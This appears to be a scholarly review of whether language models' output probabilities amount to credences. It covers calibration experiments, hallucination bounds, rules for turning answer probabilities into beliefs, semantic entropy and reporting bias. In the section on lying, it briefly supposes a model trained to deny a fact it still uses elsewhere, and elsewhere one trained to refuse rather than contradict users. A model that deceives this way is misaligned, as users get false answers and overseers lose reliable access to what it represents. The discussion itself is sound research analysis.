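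The third step is needed because a network can change the probability of an answer only by changing the probabilities of tokens. Suppose a model begins its answer with "David" 50% of the time and then always continues with "Fincher". It begins with "The" 30% of the time, and two-thirds of those answers name Fincher. It begins with "Quentin" the other 20% of the time and names Tarantino. Its confidence in Fincher is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. If its answers at this level of confidence are right only 60% of the time, it should lower the 0.7 to 0.6. The smallest change that does this lowers "David" from 0.5 to about 0.43, leaves "The" at about 0.30 and raises "Quentin" from 0.2 to about 0.27. To make this change, the network needs information at the first token about which answer each opening is likely to lead to, but not about which answer is correct.

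From this account, Nakkiran and colleagues predicted that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly, whether in a word or a sentence. They did not expect calibration from models trained by reinforcement learning, which does not use log loss. They also did not expect it when a model reasons step by step, because the network usually cannot work out its final answer to a hard problem before doing the reasoning.

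They tested these predictions in more than 650 experiments on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two datasets contained factual questions (TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA) and two contained mathematics problems (GSM8K, at primary-school level, and OpenMathInstruct, mostly at competition level). Every prompt included five solved examples in the required style. The models reasoned step by step only on the mathematics problems.

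| Model | Style of answer | Calibration expected? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Word or phrase | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Full sentence | Yes | Nearly all well calibrated |
| Base | Step by step | No | Underconfident |
| Post-trained | Word, phrase or sentence | No | Many overconfident |
| Post-trained | Step by step | No | Underconfident on GSM8K, overconfident on OpenMathInstruct |

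Base models that reason step by step are underconfident partly because of how the researchers define confidence. On a GSM8K problem, 30 of 50 attempts might reach the right number while the other 20 make various mistakes. The most common answer is almost always right in such cases, but the model's confidence in it is only 0.6, the share of attempts that gave it. The same models were well calibrated when they had to answer the mathematics questions immediately, so the subject did not cause the underconfidence.

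The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. For each of five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, they trained a small add-on to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, how the model's final answers would be distributed. The models were generally well calibrated where the add-on learned this easily and poorly calibrated where it did not. The add-on had difficulty when the models used step-by-step reasoning, and in one case where the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the proposed mechanism because the add-on was trained only on the model's own answers, with no information about whether they were right.

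Unlike Kadavath and colleagues, they found that calibration did not improve with size. Base models with fewer than a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as much larger ones, although the small models answered far fewer questions correctly. Their results for post-trained models agree with *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (Huang, Lu and Zeng, 2025), which reports overconfidence on MMLU after instruction tuning.

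The explanation also implies that pretraining can calibrate a model only to the answers found in text like its training data. If most people who wrote about *Fight Club* had credited Tarantino, a model that matched their writing would be confident and wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore say that poor calibration on TruthfulQA would be consistent with their theory, though they did not test this. Kadavath and colleagues got good results on that dataset, but they used a format that always listed the correct answer among the options.

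### Overconfidence in mathematics

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) appears to contradict these findings. It reports that several models, which it calls base models, had calibration errors above 0.3 on problems from the AMC, an American mathematics competition, and were often highly confident in wrong answers.

The conflict is probably less serious than it looks. Ma and colleagues study the effects of RLVR, and they seem to use "base" for a model that has not yet had this training. Their main model is Qwen3-8B, which Nakkiran and colleagues class as post-trained and distinguish from Qwen3-8B-Base. Ma and colleagues also calculate confidence from the token probabilities of a single response rather than from the agreement between many responses. In addition, models normally solve competition problems by step-by-step reasoning, and Nakkiran and colleagues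 do not expect calibration when models reason this way. A model with no post-training that was overconfident when it answered such problems directly would be a real counterexample.

The evidence has a larger gap for the most capable models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) found no calibration results in the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 did include some, which showed good calibration on a multiple-choice exam before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it. The conclusion that base models are well calibrated when they answer directly therefore rests mainly on open models much less capable than the current leaders.

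### Calibration without credence

Good calibration would not show that a model's probabilities are its credences. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) mentions a weather forecaster who states the average annual probability of rain every day. If it rains on 30% of days and he always says 30%, he is perfectly calibrated. A sign with "30%" painted on it would be too, though it has no degrees of belief. The forecaster's own degrees of belief may be quite different from what he says. He could see black clouds, feel certain that it will rain, and still say 30% out of habit.

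Giving every answer the same confidence can also produce an ECE of zero, as in the earlier quiz example, where all ten answers had a confidence of 0.6. But in these experiments, the language models' confidence varied between questions, and the same model was often calibrated on several datasets of very different difficulty. A forecaster who gave every answer the same confidence could not be calibrated on both an easy quiz and a hard one. The models' probabilities must therefore carry information about which questions they are likely to get right.

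Even so, a system can carry that information without having credences. Kalai and Vempala observe that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated on tokens. A trigram model is little more than a table of counts, and it mostly produces gibberish. A model might also be calibrated through imitation, a possibility Stephanie Lin and colleagues raised. Suppose a forecaster writes "70% likely" only about events that happen 70% of the time. A program that reprints her forecasts will be as well calibrated as she is, even though she made all the judgements.

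Unlike copying, the mechanism that Nakkiran and colleagues propose requires the network to have information about its answer before it chooses any words. A state that carries this information is a better candidate for a credence than the probability of a single token. But the state tracks how often the model will say "Fincher", and their theory does not require the network to represent the probability that Fincher directed the film. Kadavath and colleagues came closer to testing whether models represent that probability when they asked models to judge whether their own answers were true.

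Calibration is not necessary for credence either. An overconfident person who is wrong about half the things she is sure of is still sure of them. If a model is badly calibrated in mathematics, that counts against using its probabilities as estimates, but the model could still have credences that are too high.

### Why a calibrated model states falsehoods

Base models often produce plausible but false statements, called hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala argue that a well-calibrated base model must produce some hallucinations, even if its training data contain no errors. If they are right, hallucinations alone don't show that a model's probabilities are poor or that it has false beliefs.

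Their argument concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody could work out from other facts. Suppose a body of text contains many true statements of people's birthdays, and 20% of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. If we removed one statement at random, there would be a 20% chance that the remaining text did not contain the same fact. So there is about a 20% chance that the next birthday statement we see will contain a new fact. This way of estimating how much is missing from a sample goes back to I. J. Good.

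About a fifth of the birthday statements that people go on to write contain birthdays that are not in the model's training text, so a calibrated model must give roughly 20% of its probability to birthdays it has not seen. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and each new person has one correct date and 364 incorrect ones, so almost all of the 20% goes to falsehoods.

Kalai and Vempala prove that, with high probability, a model's hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text, minus the model's miscalibration and two terms that are usually small. The proof assumes, among other things, that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version of the bound with weaker assumptions no longer rules out a hallucination rate of zero once the training text is large enough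 relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

The original proof covers text that a model produces without a prompt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends it to questions and allows the model to answer "I don't know". The paper shows that a language model can avoid errors completely, for example by always saying "I don't know" or by reciting its training texts. But such a model does not match the distribution of human writing, and pretraining rewards models for matching it.

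The argument does not apply to all mistakes. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about facts that appear many times in its training text, or about arithmetic, where it could learn the rules. They stress that developers can reduce hallucination through post-training, though this makes the model somewhat less calibrated.

The argument shows that a false statement from a base model need not express a false belief. Suppose someone asks for the birthday of a person the model has never encountered, and the model gives each date a probability of 1/365. The program then samples "4 March". If the probabilities are credences, the model had a credence of less than 0.3% in that answer. A person that unsure would not normally name a date. Anyone who reads the probabilities as credences should therefore not treat sampled text as a sincere assertion, since the program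 will sometimes pick an answer to which the model gave a very low probability.

Kalai and Vempala's notion of calibration also differs from the one that matters for the world claim. They call a model calibrated if it produces pieces of information about as often as they occur in human writing. Without a prompt, even an excellent model will very rarely state that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, because very few texts mention it, so the low probability is not evidence that the fact is in doubt.

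## From tokens to propositions

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text, whereas credences concern propositions. "Yes", "Yeah" and "He did" are different strings, but after the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" they all affirm the same proposition. After another question, "Yes" affirms a different proposition. The world claim therefore needs a bridge principle to connect the probabilities of strings to credences in propositions.

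Suppose a model gives these probabilities to its possible answers to the question about Fincher:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.55 |
| "Yeah" | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.15 |
| "Probably" | 0.12 |
| A refusal to answer | 0.08 |
| Anything else, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

### Bridge principles for yes-or-no questions

Keeling and Street start with a simple bridge principle. A model's credence in X is the probability it gives to "Yes" after a prompt s that asks it to affirm or deny X:

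cr(X) = P(Yes | s)

In the example, this gives 0.55. The principle doesn't count "Yeah", although "Yeah" expresses the same agreement as "Yes". If the model's style became more casual and 0.30 of the probability moved from "Yes" to "Yeah", its credence by this principle would fall to 0.25, even though it would affirm the claim about Fincher as often as before.

The additive principle repairs this by summing over every token t that means the same as "Yes":

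cr(X) = Σ P(t | s)

The credence is now 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60. Keeling and Street object that models also give some probability to tokens that neither affirm nor deny anything, such as "triangle" or "Basingstoke", so the probabilities of affirmations and denials do not add up to 1. In the example they add up to 0.75, so the model would be 60% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and 15% confident that he did not. Hofweber and colleagues add that a model may avoid the question, for instance by writing that an AI cannot discuss such matters. If developers trained the model to refuse more questions about films, the additive principle would lower both credences.

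The normalised principle leaves out everything except affirmations and denials:

cr(X) = P(affirmation | s) / [P(affirmation | s) + P(denial | s)]

This gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. Hofweber and colleagues defend a version of this formula, which they call the Minimal Assent Connection. They ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and define its credence in p as the probability of assent divided by the total probability of assent and dissent. They include phrases as well as single tokens, so "I couldn't agree more" counts as assent. They suggest that in practice it may be enough to consider only "Yes" and "No", which gives 0.55 / 0.70 = 0.79 in the example.

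One could instead force the model to choose between "Yes" and "No" by adding an instruction or blocking all other tokens. Hofweber and colleagues prefer not to, because this changes either the model or the text it is continuing. They want a definition that applies to any language model as it stands.

Adding up the probabilities of whole phrases can count some answers twice, because the 0.55 for "Yes" may already include longer answers such as "Yes, he did". The first token can also be uninformative, since "I" could begin "I couldn't agree more" or "I doubt it". Keeling and Street note that there are infinitely many ways to affirm a proposition in several tokens. Researchers therefore have to use a short list or estimate the total from a sample of answers.

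Normalising also assumes that refusals have nothing to do with what the model believes. Suppose developers have trained the model not to contradict its users, so that every refusal replaces a "No". If we count the refusals as denials, the credence falls from 0.80 to 0.60 / 0.83 = 0.72. The ratio can also come from a very small share of the model's answers. A model that refuses 99% of the time, answers "Yes" 0.8% of the time and answers "No" 0.2% of the time also gets a credence of 0.80.

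### Hedged answers

Keeling and Street reject the normalised principle because of words such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". The principle excludes "triangle" because the word expresses no attitude to the claim about Fincher. But "Probably" does express a reasonable attitude to the claim, so they argue that it is arbitrary to exclude it while keeping "Yes" because of its meaning. The same objection applies to the Minimal Assent Connection.

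Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges deliberately. They argue that a hedge reports the speaker's confidence and can be right or wrong. Someone should say "I am certain" only if her credence is very high, and a model whose hedges do not match its credences violates a norm of coherence. If hedges helped to determine credences, we could not cleanly compare the hedges with the credences. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as "p, and I am quite sure of it", where only the first part is assent.

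Someone who answers "Probably" stops short of saying that Fincher directed the film, so we can't read her answer as that claim followed by a comment on her confidence.

Leaving out hedges can also distort the result, because careful speakers hedge when their credence is middling. For example, a model might answer "Probably" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with probability 0.09 and "No" with probability 0.01. The Minimal Assent Connection gives it a credence of 0.09 / 0.10 = 0.90, even though it answers with an unqualified "Yes" only 9% of the time. If the model always answered "Probably", its credence would be undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

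Keeling and Street are therefore right that an account of credence cannot ignore hedges. Hofweber and colleagues are also right that we need a separate measure of credence to tell whether a model's hedges are appropriate, but this doesn't show that the ratio of assent to dissent is the right measure.

Including the hedges is also difficult. Counting "Probably" as assent gives a credence of 0.72 / 0.87 = 0.83, which is higher than the 0.80 we get by ignoring it, even though the word expresses doubt.

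A better method would give "Probably" partial weight. Researchers sometimes assign numbers to such words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) prompts models to classify their confidence on a ten-step scale, on which "Likely" means a probability of 0.6 to 0.7. If we treat "Probably" as a synonym for "Likely" and give it a weight of 0.65, the midpoint of that range, the credence is (0.60 + 0.12 × 0.65) / 0.87 = 0.78.

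| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive | 0.55 + 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Normalised, or Minimal Assent Connection | 0.60 / 0.75 | 0.80 |
| "Probably" counts as assent | 0.72 / 0.87 | 0.83 |
| "Probably" counts as 0.65 of an assent | 0.678 / 0.87 | 0.78 |

Keeling and Street doubt that any such formula can be justified, because it combines two scales, the probability of an answer and the degree of confidence that the answer expresses. For example, the weighted formula assigns a credence of 0.65 both to a model that always answers "Probably" and to one that answers "Yes" 65% of the time and "No" 35% of the time. It gets this result for the second model by counting each "Yes" as an expression of complete confidence. But if that model's credence is really 0.65, it is never completely confident, and all its answers misrepresent its state of mind. The formula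 gives no reason to think that the two models are equally confident.

In the original example, the three ways of treating "Probably" give similar results, from 0.78 to 0.83, because the model rarely hedges. The Minimal Assent Connection may therefore be a reasonable measurement when hedges and refusals are rare, even if it fails as a definition.

### Models that lie

Hofweber and colleagues limit their account to revealed belief, which is the belief a model shows in its answers to questions. They define lying as asserting something contrary to what one believes, and they accept that their account fails for a model that has learned to lie.

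Suppose developers train a model to deny that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. When asked whether he did, it now gives "No" a probability of 0.95 and "Yes" 0.05, but it still relies on the correct fact when it recommends films by the same director. Under the Minimal Assent Connection, the model's credence that Fincher directed the film is 0.05, so its denial counts as sincere. If we used this rule to define credence in general, a model's most probable answer to a direct question could hardly ever be a lie, because the answer's probability would determine what the model believed.

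Hofweber and colleagues say it is unclear whether we can make sense of a language model's beliefs independently of the text it produces. Mentalists think we can, at least in principle, because they take credences to be internal states that help cause the model's answers. They could accept the evidence claim, that assent is evidence of credence, and treat a lying model as a case where that evidence misleads. Even when a model isn't lying, it remains open whether the probability of "Yes" tracks the truth of the proposition or only what people are likely to write.

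### Competition between wordings

The gap between strings and propositions is wider for open questions, because the same answer can take many forms. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) discuss a multiple-choice question about what someone should use if he wants to submerge himself in water. The options are "Coffee cup", "Whirlpool bath", "Cup" and "Puddle". A person compares these four, but a language model spreads its probability over every possible string and may give much of it to "Bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list. "Whirlpool bath" is a rare phrase, so it can end up with a lower probability than "Puddle".

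Another of their examples is a question about the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3, a 2020 model, gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "Canada" a higher probability than "U.S. of A.". The probability of "U.S. of A." is low mainly because people seldom write it. It would be absurd to conclude that the model had different opinions about the country's population under its two names.

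Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by dividing the probability of an answer y after the question x by its probability after a generic phrase d, such as "the answer is:":

score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | d)

"Surface Form Competition" (Holtzman et al., 2021) scores each answer by dividing its probability after the question by its probability after a short generic prompt. A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out. The paper tests this method on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of eight sizes, using 16 sets of questions. At every size, choosing the answer with the highest score gave the best or joint-best accuracy on most of the sets. With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on a test of elementary science rose from 33% to 58%.

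The score helps to choose an answer, but it is not a credence, because it measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. If the question raises the probability of "Whirlpool bath" from 0.0001 to 0.01, the score is 100, but the answer is still improbable. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that the score also penalises popular answers. If a model assigns an answer a high probability across many questions, the denominator is large and the score falls.

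They also show that competition between wordings cannot have changed the model's choice if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two. For example, if "Whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "Puddle" has 0.35, only 0.10 is left for all other strings. Even if every one of them meant "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45.

The same reasoning applies to the Fincher example. "Yes" has probability 0.55 and "No" has 0.15, leaving 0.30 for all other answers. Even if we counted all of those as "No", the total would be only 0.45, so the model favours "Yes" however we classify them. But its credence could be anywhere from 0.55, if they all count as denials, to 0.85, if they all count as assent. It is therefore much easier to tell which answer a model favours than to determine its credence.

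Listing the options in the prompt removes most of the competition for probability between different wordings of the same answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models and found that, when the prompt included lettered options and one solved example, nearly all the probability went to the letters. When it included the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the instruction-tuned models' choices.

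Listing the answer options in the prompt does not necessarily bring the probabilities closer to the model's credences. On MMLU, showing models the options without the question raised the average probability of the listed answers from about 0% to 67%. Without a question, the models could not have been judging which answer was correct. Two older models with no post-training were also most accurate when the prompt did not list the options. These results give some support to Hofweber and colleagues' reluctance to force a model into a fixed format, since the format can affect which answer the model gives the highest probability.

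### Grouping answers by meaning

A more direct solution is to add up the probabilities of all the answers that mean the same thing. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, define the probability of a meaning c after a question x as

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x),

where the sum runs over every string s with that meaning. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The probability of the meaning that Paris is the capital is 0.9. This extends the additive principle from yes-or-no questions to open ones, and it is the idea behind the test of semantic calibration by Nakkiran and colleagues.

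To decide whether two answers mean the same thing, Kuhn and colleagues check whether each entails the other in the context of the question. On its own, "Paris" entails nothing about France, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it means the same as "The capital of France is Paris". They used a smaller language model to judge entailment. Its groupings matched their own labels for 300 answers about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

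They then calculate the entropy of the distribution over meanings, which they call semantic entropy. It is low when one meaning has most of the probability. In the Paris example, the entropy is 0.94 if we treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers and 0.33 if we group them, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested whether this measure predicts mistakes. They took ten answers per question from several open models and compared methods by how often each gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing would score 0.5. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy over individual wordings averaged 0.69. Probabilities of meanings are therefore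 a better guide to a model's reliability than probabilities of strings, as one would expect if they were closer to its credences.

Semantic entropy doesn't detect errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has learned a common misconception and gives the same wrong answer ten times, its semantic entropy is zero. This matters for catching mistakes, but not for whether the probabilities are credences, because a credence in a false proposition can be high.

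The numbers researchers calculate can also differ from the sum in the formula. A string's probability shrinks as the string gets longer, so Farquhar and colleagues average the log probabilities of its tokens instead of adding them. The groups' scores may then add up to more than 1, so the researchers have to rescale them. They also tried counting how many sampled answers fell into each group, which worked about as well. For questions about credence, the count is easier to interpret because it estimates how often the model gives an answer with that meaning.

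Grouping answers requires judging which differences matter. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. One sampled answer gave 1998 and two gave 1 October 1998. Their method put the year and the date in separate groups and wrongly classified the model as uncertain.

The example also shows that counting only equivalent answers gives the wrong credence for some propositions. All three answers imply that the launch took place in 1998. To get the model's credence in that proposition, we should count every answer that entails it, which gives 3/3 instead of 1/3. The answer "1998" is consistent with a launch on 1 October, so it shouldn't count against that more specific claim. A bridge principle for open questions has to distinguish answers that contradict a proposition from answers that are merely less specific.

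### The wording of the question

Keeling and Street point out that a model's probabilities can differ between paraphrases of a question, and grouping answers doesn't remove these differences. Suppose a bridge principle gives a credence of 0.80 after "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and 0.70 after "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?". Using only one of these questions would favour its wording arbitrarily. The Minimal Assent Connection always uses "Is it the case that p?", which produces a single number, but it gives no reason to prefer that wording to the others.

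Hofweber and colleagues deal with a similar problem about negation. A model might have a credence of 0.80 that Fincher directed the film and 0.30 that he did not, because a separate question measures each. They regard this as a failure of rationality in the model, not a fault in their definition. They can say this because a proposition and its negation are different propositions, so a model can have credences in them that don't fit together. The same response isn't available for paraphrases, which express a single proposition. If the rule assigns that proposition both 0.80 and 0.70, it doesn't determine the model's credence.

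One reply is to average over many wordings. This makes sense on the evidence claim, since averaging reduces errors that differ from one wording to another, though it can't remove an error that all the wordings share. Keeling and Street accept that such a method might help, but they ask for an independent reason to think that it would measure the model's credences.

Averaging works less well as a definition. Someone has to decide which wordings to include and how much weight to give each. If we weight wordings by how often people use them, a model's credence about Fincher will depend partly on how English speakers phrase their questions. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) assigns a credence to a class of equivalent questions paired with a class of equivalent answers, and treats the numbers that researchers calculate as estimates of it. This is the right structure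 for a credence in a proposition, but a model may not have a credence with that structure, and the paper uses tests of coherence to investigate whether it does.

The other reply is to index credences to wordings, so that the model has a credence of 0.80 when asked one way and 0.70 when asked another. This is harmless when the wording gives evidence about the claim. "Is it really true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" hints that the claim may be false, and a person might reasonably become less confident on hearing it. But if neither wording gives any evidence about the film, a credence indexed to a wording is not a credence in the proposition. It also cannot guide decisions as credences do for Ramsey or Savage, because someone deciding whether to buy a ticket that pays £1 if Fincher directed the film needs one number, however the seller phrases the offer.

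Wording may affect how a model uses a probability, as well as the probability itself. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities models state with their decisions under several equivalent descriptions of the same choice. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the prompt described the action as placing a bet. The strongest models showed little of this effect. These results concern decisions rather than the probability of "Yes", but they suggest that some inconsistency arises after a model has formed an estimate. If so, a model could give two different answers without having two different credences.

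The objection is more serious the more the numbers vary. If paraphrases move a model's credence between 0.78 and 0.82, a defender of the world claim can reasonably say that it is about 0.8, since human credences are hardly more precise. If they move it between 0.3 and 0.9, the average is 0.6, but nothing in the model's answers singles out 0.6 as its degree of belief.

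## Probabilities of words and probabilities of events

Even if "heads" were the only way to write that a coin had landed heads, with no paraphrases or hedges, the probability a model gives to "heads" could still differ from the coin's chance of landing heads. How often a word appears depends both on what happens in the world and on what people choose to write about it. Wagner and Abend use this difference to argue against treating token probabilities as probabilities of events.

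### The biased coin

Wagner and Abend distinguish three tasks: estimating the distribution of text, predicting the best response, and estimating the distribution of events. They use the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time to show that the ideal output differs from task to task.

A model that estimates the distribution of text should give "heads" the probability with which writers use it. If people who toss this coin always write about it when it lands heads, but only half the time when it lands tails, a hundred tosses will produce about 60 reports of heads and 20 of tails. A model with the lowest possible log loss on these reports gives "heads" a probability of 0.75, its share of the reports. Real models do seem to favour the word. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025), which Wagner and Abend cite, reports that models generally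 leaned towards heads even when the prompt described the coin as fair.

Now suppose someone asks a model which way an unseen toss landed and marks the answer right or wrong. As with the linear score, the best model gives "heads" a probability of 1. It is right 60% of the time, compared with 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% for a model whose probabilities match the coin's bias.

Neither of these models gives the coin's bias, which is 0.6. Wagner and Abend recommend asking a model for the bias directly, a method they call second-order prediction. A model that aims to be accurate then has good reason to write "60%", because that is the correct answer.

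| Task | Ideal output for the coin |
|---|---|
| Estimating the distribution of text | "Heads" with probability 0.75 |
| Predicting the best response | "Heads" with probability 1 |
| Estimating the distribution of events | A written answer of "60%" |

In second-order prediction, the relevant number is the one stated in the answer, such as "60%" for the chance of heads. An ideal model would give that answer a probability close to 1, so the token probabilities don't measure the chance of heads either. Under Buchanan and Dogramaci's account of credence, we would also look to the content of the answer.

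Wagner and Abend mostly match the tasks to the stages of training, with base models estimating text and post-trained models predicting responses, and they use this to explain why post-trained models appear overconfident. But they point out that the kind of text matters too. If a body of text consists of guesses by people who always name the more likely side, a base model trained on it with log loss will also give "heads" a probability of 1.

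### Correct belief and faithful reporting

To work out when output probabilities and event probabilities agree, Wagner and Abend imagine that a writer produces the text. The writer has beliefs about the coin and some rule for turning those beliefs into words. The prompt gives evidence about both. For a writer who has not seen the toss, the ideal probability of "heads" is

P("heads" | prompt) = Σ P(f | prompt) × P(f produces "heads"),

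where the sum runs over the rules f that the writer might be following. Suppose the writer knows that the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The prompt leaves it equally likely that he always names the likelier side and that he picks a side at random in proportion to its chance. The probability of "heads" is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, although the writer's belief is exactly right whichever rule he follows.

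They conclude that the output will match the chance of the event if two conditions hold together:

1. Correct belief: the writer's estimate equals the real chance.
2. Faithful reporting: the writer produces each answer with a probability equal to his estimate.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A writer who wrongly thinks the coin is fair, but out of habit writes "heads" 60% of the time, will match the coin by luck.

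Both conditions often fail. Wagner and Abend describe a model that answers the question of whether the Earth is flat or round in the proportions found in a survey of American adults. It would assert that the Earth is flat in about 10% of conversations, which faithfully reports what people believe and badly misjudges the shape of the Earth. Faithful reporting fails whenever writers try to be right, since they do best by always giving their best guess. (People don't always do what is best here. Wagner and Abend note that humans tend to add some randomness to their predictions.)

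If the writer saw the toss and always reports what he saw, the output matches the chance of heads. So a prompt can in principle make token probabilities informative about events, by making clear that the text is a complete and honest record. In their abstract in the programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference, Wagner and Abend call second-order prediction "the only theoretically sound method". This is too strong, because their own analysis describes conditions in which token probabilities would be enough.

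Their question is also slightly different from the question about credence. A credence can be wrong, so whether an output probability is a credence doesn't depend on whether the belief is correct, but it depends heavily on whether the model reports the belief faithfully. The world claim requires the model to give answers in proportion to its confidence, and a model that is trying to answer correctly would not do this. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, and must answer "Yes" or "No", will answer "Yes" every time. If a model with credences answers the same way, a probability of 0.99 on "Yes" shows only that its credence is above ½.

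Wagner and Abend make a similar point with an example of two models asked for someone's date of birth. One gives a date without qualification, and the other gives the same date but expresses uncertainty. If neither has a better candidate, both should give that date every time, so the probability of producing it may not show which model is more confident.

A defender of the world claim might reply that pretraining only fits base models to text and doesn't train them to answer correctly. But then writers' habits, including their habit of leaving things out, determine the probabilities.

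### Reporting bias

People tend to report the unusual and omit the obvious, a tendency called reporting bias. Most bananas in shops are yellow, for example, so writers tend to mention a banana's colour when it is something else. Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) found in *The World of an Octopus* that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in a large collection of digitised books, which means "green banana" makes up about 81% of the two phrases' combined occurrences.

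To test whether language models inherit reporting bias, Paik and colleagues asked crowdworkers how often 521 familiar objects appear in each of eleven colours. They compared these ratings with phrase counts from books and with the probabilities that models such as GPT-2 and RoBERTa gave to colour words in sentences like "Most bananas are yellow". The models' probabilities correlated with the counts at about 0.63 but with the human ratings at only 0.40 to 0.43. The models did worst on objects with one typical colour. In the books, a colour word came before the names of these objects 5.6% of the time, compared with 20% for objects like shirts and cars, which can be any colour.

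If we knew how writers' habits skew what gets reported, we could correct for them. In the coin example, writers report every toss that lands heads and half of those that land tails. Dividing the text probabilities by these rates gives 0.75 / 1 = 0.75 for heads and 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5 for tails, and normalising gives 0.75 / 1.25 = 0.6, the coin's true bias. Wagner and Abend mention this general strategy of learning about one distribution from biased samples of another. The correction requires information about the writers that the token probabilities do not contain, and because the rates will differ for coins, bananas and film directors, no single correction can serve as a bridge principle for every proposition.

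The problem with colours shrank considerably as models grew. Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, gave models prompts like "It is known that most bananas have the color" and compared the probabilities of the eleven colours. RoBERTa-large, with about 335 million parameters, ranked "green" highest for bananas. For objects with one typical colour, counting phrases in books identified the right colour 44% of the time. The largest version of GPT-3, with about 175 billion parameters, was right 82% of the time when the prompt included five solved examples, and Google's PaLM, with 540 billion, was right 81% of the time. Their rankings of the colours also agreed more closely with human judgement than with the counts.

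These results don't refute Wagner and Abend, but they show why the prompt matters so much. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models may have learned how writers use the word "most", because unusual colours may rarely appear in sentences that contain it. Beginning a sentence with "It is known that most bananas" signals that something obvious will follow, so in such text a good prediction of the next word is also a good description of bananas. However, the study mainly measured whether the model ranked the right colour first. By that measure, a model is correct whether it gives "yellow" a probability of 0.4 or 0.95, a difference that matters if the probability is a credence.

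Rankings can also be wrong when the event is unusual. *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested whether models give higher probabilities to descriptions of improbable events than to descriptions of impossible ones. The models did not do so reliably when the possible event was atypical and the description of the impossible one used words closely related to the context. The paper suggests that models' earlier successes at judging how likely events are may largely reflect sensitivity to what is typical and which words go together. Someone with sensible credences should be more confident of an odd event than of an impossible one, however well the words describing the impossible one fit the context.

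### Completing a sentence and naming the likeliest word

The difference between estimating text and predicting a response is also central to a dispute about how to test models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares two ways to find out what a model has learned about English. Researchers can enter "The keys to the cabinet" and read off the probabilities of "is" and "are", or they can quote the same words and ask, "What word is most likely to come next?" According to Hu and Levy, a model that performed the second task perfectly would give the next word the same distribution in both cases.

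Wagner and Abend reply that the gap Hu and Levy found reflects a real difference between two distributions and should not count as a fault in the models. Suppose that "are" follows the quoted words 60% of the time and is the most common continuation. A good model of text gives "are" a probability of 0.6 after those words. But if the model is asked which word is most likely to come next, the correct answer is "are", so a model that answers perfectly gives it a probability close to 1.

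Wagner and Abend are right about what a perfect answer would look like, but this does not explain all of Hu and Levy's results. Hu and Levy tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, on several tasks. In one, they removed the last word from sentences and scored a model by the log probability it gave to the original word. This score is log loss with its sign reversed, so a model does worse if it gives nearly all its probability to the most likely word when other words are also fairly common. Wagner and Abend would therefore expect a model that answers the question well to score poorly on this task.

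Another task used 395 pairs of sentences such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". Hu and Levy counted how often a model gave the plausible word a higher probability than the implausible one. Moving probability towards the likelier word doesn't change which word is more probable, so a model that answered the question perfectly would score exactly as well as its own sentence completions. Across the experiments, including two on grammar, reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. Wagner and Abend's distinction doesn't explain why the models' answers sometimes failed to match the word they gave the higher probability.

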